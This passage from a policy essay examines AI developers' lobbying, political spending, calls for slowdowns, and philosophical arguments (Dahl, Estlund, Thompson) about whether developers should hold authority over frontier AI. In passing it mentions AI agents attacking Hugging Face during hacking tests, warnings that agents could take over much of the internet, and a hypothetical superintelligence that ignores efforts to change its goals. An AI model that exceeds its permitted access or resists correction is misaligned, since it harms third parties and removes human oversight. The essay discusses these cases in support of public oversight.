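| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | Called an early version too broad, welcomed the final one | Opposed a freeze, wants states free to go further | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse | Welcomed the final version | In favour | Signed |
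| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse | No prominent position | In favour | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse | An industry alliance it co-founded called the bill unworkable | In favour | Refused |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position | No clear position | Signed only the safety chapter |

Whether a developer has a mission body does not explain these positions well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 along with Google and Meta, and Musk supported it even though xAI had already given up its public-benefit status. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of those changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". More than a hundred employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

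OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the risks concern national security. This was reasonable, but two years after the veto there is still no federal law. OpenAI's position has also changed. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

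SB 53 was easier to support because it mostly required what leading developers already did. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among the bill's opponents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

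### Whether Congress should overrule the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI regulation for ten years without putting any federal safety rules in place. Dario Amodei argued against this in The New York Times and asked for a national transparency law instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. The Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

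OpenAI made a more generous offer in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls it "reverse federalism". Congress would copy state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, and then override state law. Developers would have one set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain some protection.

Under this plan, though, no state could respond to a new danger by passing stricter rules. Illinois added an audit requirement less than a year after California had left one out of its law. If Congress had adopted a similar plan based on California's law alone, Illinois could not have added that requirement.

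Anthropic published its own framework the following week. Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as strict as its proposal. The proposal would tie fines to global revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a "surgical" override of state rules that would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

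By November Amodei had moved further towards supporting state regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei added that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness, a position that would expose his own company to more legal risk.

### Political money in the 2026 midterms

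Much of the industry's political money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two networks dominated:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its other large donors.
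- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Their combined spending was more than a quarter of all AI super PAC money. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little to discourage politicians from supporting regulation.

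Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It lost its biggest competitive race, a Senate contest in South Carolina where linked committees had spent $4.8 million. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These figures leave out state elections. Meta, which opposes state AI laws, set up its own committees for those races, and The New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million on them in 2026.

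Brockman's donations are especially awkward for OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules among the aims of super PACs backed by OpenAI and the Andreessen Horowitz venture fund. The money is Brockman's own, and he may sincerely prefer national rules to state ones. But he paid to defeat politicians who had passed modest safety laws, and later in the year he signed a call for much stricter limits.

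Voters' short-term concerns may lead them to support politicians who want to restrain AI developers for long-term reasons, despite the usual complaint that voters are short-sighted. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sledge describes public anger over data centres and fears about jobs, which are mostly concerns about the present.

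### The appeals for restraint

While their allies were spending on elections, people inside the AI companies began asking the government to help slow AI down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools for a slowdown but were not yet asking for the slowdown itself.

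OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's statement that the world may need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more worried after the attack, which he describes in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

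On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He proposed that every frontier company have outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government help, and that democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He may be right about pausing, but that is a poor reason to delay preparing the necessary laws.

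Eleven days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

Both companies published more detailed requests on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait and let the government block dangerous training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

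Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggests that Altman is himself in a position to act on his concern.

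### Why a developer might ask for limits

Axios describes the serious answer to the joke as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or keep racing. The illustrative numbers below show how good each result is for developer A and then for developer B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down and get 3. A penalty greater than 1 for racing makes slowing down the better choice. With a penalty of 2, A gets 2 by racing if B slows down and −1 if B races, each 1 less than it would get by slowing down. With a penalty of 0.5, both still race. California's $1 million fines are probably far too small to change such a decision.

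A developer in this position can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. But by asking for one, it also admits that its mission is not enough to make it slow down as much as it thinks it should. VandeHei and Allen similarly write that the developers do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race.

A selfish company might also ask for limits, because if all the leading developers slow down together, they can spend less on computing without losing customers to each other. Competition law restricts such agreements partly for this reason. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

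### David Sacks and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often in ways that hurt smaller competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks Amodei wants this. He objects that evaluators and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that make many small, customised models cannot.

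He would be right about a law that imposed the same compliance cost on large and small developers. If that cost were $20 million a year, it would be about 0.03% of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 100% for a start-up with $20 million. Such a law would help Anthropic greatly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this problem because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

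Sacks has a stronger case about an October draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would count a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will pass that threshold. But models with dangerous abilities are also getting cheaper to train, and a small company's model could help someone build a weapon. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework calls for reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

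Several of Anthropic's other requests make little sense as attempts at regulatory capture. Fines tied to revenue would cost the largest companies most, and keeping state laws and lawsuits in place would expose Anthropic to more of both. A waiting period for much stronger models would mainly slow whoever is ahead and let others catch up. The company also proposed a system for assigning evaluators, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one.

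Karpf objects that even independent evaluators may become too close to the industry. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He also wants the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing laws more aggressively. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons for better-paid public inspectors and stronger enforcement rather than for leaving developers alone.

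Anthropic's record since 2024 therefore looks more like a request for help restraining itself and its rivals than an attempt to capture regulators, although it was cautious about SB 1047 when its support could have mattered most. OpenAI's record is harder to defend, because it opposed SB 1047 and its president funded the campaign against state rules. Neither sincerity nor attempted capture would support the claim that developers are better custodians than governments. If developers are sincere in asking for rules, they think they need a government to restrain them, and if they are seeking capture, their missions have not stopped them from lobbying like ordinary companies.

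Elected officials have been slow to accept the offer. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first appeal, the developers signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Eleven weeks after the appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. That is a short time for a legislature; California took a year to replace SB 1047 with a weaker law. But Amodei had warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. If Congress takes as long as California did, its law will come too late to prevent such a takeover.

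## Whether a longer time horizon would justify developers' authority

Suppose one AI developer reliably thought 50 years ahead, while every elected government thought only as far as the next election. People would still have to decide whether that developer should have the final say over advanced AI. Philosophers have argued about such claims to authority since Plato, who wanted wise and selfless "guardians" to rule his ideal city.

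### How anyone could check a guardian

The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised guardianship in *Democracy and its critics* (1989) and restated his objections more briefly in *On Democracy* (1998). Guardians, as he describes them, claim to know better than most people what is good for everyone and how to achieve it, though they do not think their own interests matter more than other people's. A developer with a mission to benefit humanity would have to claim similar knowledge if it wanted the final say.

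Dahl replies that guardians would need both superior knowledge and a devotion to the public good that survives the temptations of power. Patients follow a doctor's advice because the doctor knows more, but they still decide whether to have the treatment. A government can likewise rely on experts without giving them the final decision. Most major policies also trade some of one good for more of another, and technical knowledge cannot settle how much to give up.

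In a lecture published as *Las armas nucleares* (1985), Dahl tested this argument on nuclear weapons, which seem an unusually good case for rule by experts. He compared two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gave no probabilities, but if they were 5% and 20%, the expected number of deaths would be about the same. The choice would then depend on how much worse it is to lose a whole country than a quarter of one, and physicists have no special insight into that. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of earlier medical cures.

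Dahl was also unimpressed by the nuclear experts' technical record. American planners put several warheads on each missile although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence still had no reliable emergency power supply. OpenAI's failures before the attack on Hugging Face were similar, because its staff had plenty of technical skill but did not pass on a warning.

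Devotion to the public good is even harder to check. Dahl asks who would choose the first guardians, whether they would pick their successors "like the members of a club", and who could dismiss them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the public cannot remove a trustee.

Shaveko objects to Dahl's argument in *The democracy and substantive justice*, saying that governing takes abilities and virtues that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but Dahl needs only the weaker claim that nobody is so clearly superior that others should give them complete and final authority over the state. Developers do not ask for that much authority, and they cannot tax or imprison anyone. Dahl's argument is therefore a strong objection to leaving developers unsupervised, but a much weaker objection to letting them run their own businesses.

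### Being right and being in charge

Even a perfect test of wisdom would not show that the wisest people have authority over others. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. To someone who claims this power because they know best, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy."

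Estlund uses religion to argue that knowing best is not enough to justify political power. One religion might be true, and its leaders might therefore know best how everyone should live. Most people would still deny that those leaders may force their rules on reasonable people who doubt the religion. Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many people who are simply mistaken have qualified points of view, but people who want to dominate other races, for example, do not.

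Reasonable people often disagree about AI. Some think nobody should build superintelligence, while others think every year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented. A developer might be right about this and still be unable to justify its authority in terms that both groups could reasonably accept.

The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this point in an online debate, observing that a majority bosses people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) but added that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan then wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard of acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right.

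Estlund's theory has a partial answer, because he does not think numbers are enough. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence and argument make it more likely to be right. The suspicion of circularity is harder to answer, since somebody has to decide which points of view are qualified. But a developer's board does badly even by the looser standard of a jury, because it hears mainly from its own management, in private, and the people at risk have no right to give evidence.

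The argument applies imperfectly to AI. A company does not command anyone by releasing a model, and its customers have agreed to use the product, much as patients agree to treatment. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking tests. Anyone who says that governments should stand aside because a developer knows better has to answer Estlund's question, because they are claiming that the developer may decide for people who have not consented.

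### Judging authority by its results

Some philosophers judge a system of government only by how well it works. Richard Arneson defends this view in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019). He imagines five people roped together on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two demand an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and puts others in serious danger.

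In another of his examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training. Everyone has a duty to help, and helping effectively means obeying the lifeguards. Someone who thinks AI is a comparable emergency might want the rest of us to obey the developers.

Unlike lifeguards, AI developers help create the danger they offer to manage, and they compete with each other while managing it. They also disagree about what to do, whereas everyone on the beach agrees on the goal of a rescue.

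Arneson does not think that experts have a right to rule. Even if they wrote better laws, equal voting might lead to better results overall by encouraging public spirit and cooperation. He also sees no neutral way to test whether people are good at moral judgement, as opposed to being well informed or clever. He supports democracy, though he doubts that voters will make the sacrifices for future people and the poor in other countries that climate change requires.

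The claim that developers would do better than the available alternatives is the most promising defence of their authority because it does not require them to be wise. But it makes their authority depend on their record, so a stated mission does not support that authority until it changes what they do.

*Authority and Expertise* sets another condition for an expert's authority to be justified: obeying the expert must not create problems very similar to those it should correct. If the reason for obeying developers is that voters and politicians are short-sighted, developers must not be short-sighted for reasons of their own, and the pressure to race their rivals makes that hard.

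Developers know more than governments about their own models, and officials who ignored that knowledge would make worse decisions. But the philosopher Fabienne Peter points out in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Developers can measure how well a model hacks, but they know much less about how a society would cope with millions of copies of it. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model had crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds.

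Developers can also share what they know. A government could require them to admit inspectors and hand over test results, and it could hire people who understand the inspections and the results. If officials are ignorant, that is a reason to give them better access and more staff. It justifies leaving the decision to developers only if there is no time to provide them.

### People who have no vote

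A defender of developers can also use the democratic argument to support them. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, but what American companies build will affect everyone. People who are not yet born have no vote anywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have missions to benefit all of humanity, so perhaps they represent people abroad and future generations better than Congress does.

In *Representing future generations* (2010), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls the bias of democracies towards living citizens "presentism". He also rejects the usual separation of foreigners from future citizens because, over a long enough period, a country's future citizens are as likely to descend from today's foreigners as from its current citizens. Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, similarly discusses how democratic governments might have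 to consider the global poor and future generations as well as their own citizens.

American policy gives the argument some support. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated every foreign national as a possible danger. It probably would not have issued that order if foreigners could vote in American elections.

People who can't vote for a government have no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic either. Dahl recalls John Stuart Mill's complaint that Parliament never looked at a question through the eyes of a working man. Mill argued that people with no say have nobody to speak up for them, but he did not accuse Parliament's members of bad intentions. A farmer in Kenya has even less influence over Anthropic's trustees than an American voter has over Congress.

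A mission for humanity may also narrow in practice. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance, a limit that mainly protects people inside the United States. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want democracies, led by the United States, to stay ahead in AI. There are respectable arguments for these positions, but neither company consulted the rest of humanity about them.

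Emmelhainz suggests in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that experts make democracy more complete if they speak for future people within democratic decisions. This supports listening to developers' scientists, and perhaps giving future people an official advocate, but it does not support private control.

### What trustees owe future people

Thompson proposes that the living should act as "trustees of the democratic process". Because we know little about what future people will want, we should make sure they can make their own collective decisions rather than choose their way of life for them. At a minimum, we should leave them as much capacity to do so as we have. A more demanding version would give them as much control as we can without reducing our own.

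This principle changes what counts as a good long-range mission. Imagine that a developer builds a superintelligence that keeps everyone healthy and rich but ignores any attempt to change its goals. The developer might believe it has fulfilled its mission to benefit humanity, but by Thompson's standard it has failed, even if future people enjoy the result, because they can no longer govern themselves.

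In November 2026, OpenAI promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That promise comes close to Thompson's principle, as do precautions against an AI takeover. The principle gives developers strong reasons for restraint but no right to decide what the future should be like.

Thompson also sees some good in presentism, because it makes democracies less willing than other governments to sacrifice a living generation for a distant utopia. An actor that gives great weight to billions of future people could accept great harm to people alive now if it believed the harm would bring a better future sooner. A longer time horizon can therefore make a custodian with wrong beliefs about the future more dangerous.

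### Insulation and the correction of mistakes

In the earlier model, the company with a secure position looked further ahead because it had a 61% chance of still being in place after ten years. The public benefits from that security only if the company is a wise custodian, because a bad one would have the same chance of remaining in place.

Fried and Reiter call the people in charge of OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions "agents without principals", because they act on behalf of others who cannot give them instructions. This also makes their mistakes hard to correct, as at Ben & Jerry's.

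A simple calculation shows when correction is worth its price. Suppose that a custodian decides correctly with probability *p*. A correct decision that stands brings a gain *G*, a wrong one brings a loss *L*, and a decision that others reverse brings nothing. Outsiders with the power to overrule the custodian reverse a share *c* of its wrong decisions, but also a share *w* of its correct ones. The average results are:

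Nobody can overrule the custodian: pG − (1 − p)L

Outsiders can overrule it: p(1 − w)G − (1 − p)(1 − c)L

The power to overrule improves the average result if

(1 − p)cL > pwG

As an illustration, suppose a custodian is right 90% of the time, and fairly foolish outsiders reverse half of its mistakes and 30% of its correct decisions. If *L* is the harm from a mistake and *G* is the benefit of a correct decision, the outsiders prevent an average of 0.05*L* in harm per decision and lose 0.27*G* in benefits. Their power is therefore worthwhile if a mistake does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. That is probably not the case for an ordinary product, but it easily might be for a decision that could kill millions of people.

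But someone has to reverse the mistake in time. If outsiders can undo only 5% of mistakes, because the damage is usually done before they notice, a mistake has to do 54 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. Voters' power to punish a developer after a catastrophe is of little use, so the most dangerous decisions need a check beforehand.

Caution is also usually easier to reverse than recklessness, because a developer can release a withheld model later but may never be able to recall a dangerous one it has released. The main exception is a long pause that lets a reckless rival take the lead, which the developer may not be able to reverse either. The general pattern still suggests that people who can stop a project should have more protection from pressure than people who can approve it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to stop a release, although most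 of its members also sit on the company's board.

### Authority that nobody granted

In his lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl distinguishes delegated authority from authority that people have given up for good. If officials abuse delegated authority, the people can take it back, but under true guardianship their only remedy is revolution.

AI developers have authority over the technology because they built it before lawmakers decided who should control it. Nobody delegated that authority to them, but nobody has permanently surrendered it either, since Congress could restrict them at any time. A central bank, by contrast, has a task that a legislature gave it and can take away.

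A defender of developers' authority might reply that companies in a free country do not need permission to make things. This is a good default for most products, but the right has never been unlimited. Until 1938, American drug makers could sell new medicines without showing the government that they were safe. Congress changed the law that year, after one medicine poisoned more than 100 people. The companies' earlier freedom did not mean the public had chosen them to decide which risks were acceptable.

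Congress's silence about frontier AI does not grant developers authority either. Estlund criticises the idea that people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits, because nobody can consent to something without realising it. Similarly, a legislature that has simply failed to agree on a bill has neither decided to trust developers nor set them a goal.

The conditions that two attorneys general imposed on OpenAI come closest to a real grant of authority, because they make the company's freedom depend on meeting duties that officials can enforce. But the attorneys general were reviewing a charity's restructuring. They did not decide whether OpenAI should build superintelligence, and charity law gave them no power to decide that for the country.

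Developers' authority may also become harder to take back over time. Once an army, a banking system and a power grid all depend on one company's models, officials will find it much harder to switch those models off. It is therefore risky to let developers exercise authority they have not been granted while waiting for them to prove themselves.

### If superintelligence is only a few years away

Developers' own forecasts weaken the argument that they should have control because they look further ahead than elected governments. Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 and Amodei's warning about agents taking over much of the internet both fall within one presidential term.

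The table shows how much difference this makes. It uses the earlier formula and the same illustrative numbers to calculate the value today of a precaution that brings a benefit of 100 when the danger arrives.

| Years until the danger | Politician with even odds every four years | Company in a close race | Actor who cares only about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 82 |
| 4 | 46 | 34 | 92 |
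| 2 | 68 | 58 | 96 |

At ten years, the actor with the ideal mission values the precaution more than five times as much as the politician does, but at two years only about 40% more. If the precaution costs 10, the politician has reason to pay for it in every row.

Politicians may still not act, since voters may give them no more credit for acting than they gave for disaster preparedness. But a longer time horizon would not solve that problem.

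With so little time, speed, knowledge and restraint matter more than a long time horizon. Executives can act quickly in both companies and governments, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, while legislatures are much slower. Developers know more, but governments are better able to impose restraint because they can stop several rivals at once, though they may not use that power well.

If the forecasts are wrong and superintelligence is 30 years away, a long horizon is much more valuable. But legislatures would also have decades to hire experts, write laws and decide what authority to give developers, so bypassing them as an emergency measure would be hard to justify. A developer therefore cannot easily argue both that the danger is too close for democracy to handle and that its foresight over many decades entitles it to take charge.

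One argument for a long horizon holds even on the shortest forecasts. A decision in 2028 about which goals to give a superintelligence could affect people for centuries. Voters have a stronger interest in surviving the next few years than in what happens to people in 2300. Someone should speak for those people, and under Thompson's principle, that representative should keep future generations' options open.

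### Public enforcement of a private mission

A developer's mission and a government's authority can also support each other. The developer supplies technical knowledge and perhaps a sincere concern for the future, while public officials hold it to its promises when they become expensive to keep.

Thompson speculates about creating public trustees for future generations, who could temporarily stop a government action that threatened future people's ability to govern themselves. They could not overrule the government permanently, because an independent court would review each challenge. He has governments in mind, but the idea could apply to developers too.

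1. A developer writes its main precautions into a public document, including the test results that would make it stop.
2. Before it weakens a precaution or trains a model beyond an agreed level of ability, it notifies a public office and explains how people would stay in control.
3. The office's inspectors, who have a legal right to enter the company and question its staff, check the explanation.
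4. If they are not satisfied, the office can halt the project for a fixed period, such as 60 days.
5. A court decides whether the halt continues, and the legislature can change the rules for everyone.

California's SB 53 already covers much of the first step, and the draft SAFE AI Act would provide the inspectors. Under the full procedure, Anthropic could not have removed its pledge to pause without first defending the change.

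The arrangement would need duties specific enough for a court to judge. A court could test compliance with "do not train a model beyond this level until its weights are secure against theft by a hostile state", but "benefit humanity" is too vague. Some choices would still be moral ones, such as how much risk to accept for a medical breakthrough. Experts have no special right to make those choices, so ordinary citizens could help make them. Thompson describes an assembly in British Columbia whose members, chosen more or less at random, studied the province's electoral system for nine months. By all accounts, nearly all of them became remarkably competent in a technical subject.

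As in the prisoner's dilemma, penalties would have to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules and apply to every frontier developer. A small fine would not always outweigh that gain, but a halt to training might.

Officials would need limits too. One judge described the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as retaliation, which shows how a government might use such an office to punish a company it dislikes. Published reasons, short deadlines and an appeal to a court would make this harder. Thompson worries that trustees could have too much power and use it for their own purposes, but he thinks they are more likely to have too little. That seems right for an office that faces some of the world's richest companies.

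A national office would still leave most of humanity unrepresented. Thompson thinks the world will eventually need an international trustee as well, because borders matter less the further ahead we look. By 2010, however, member states had blocked every formal proposal for a guardian of future generations at the United Nations.
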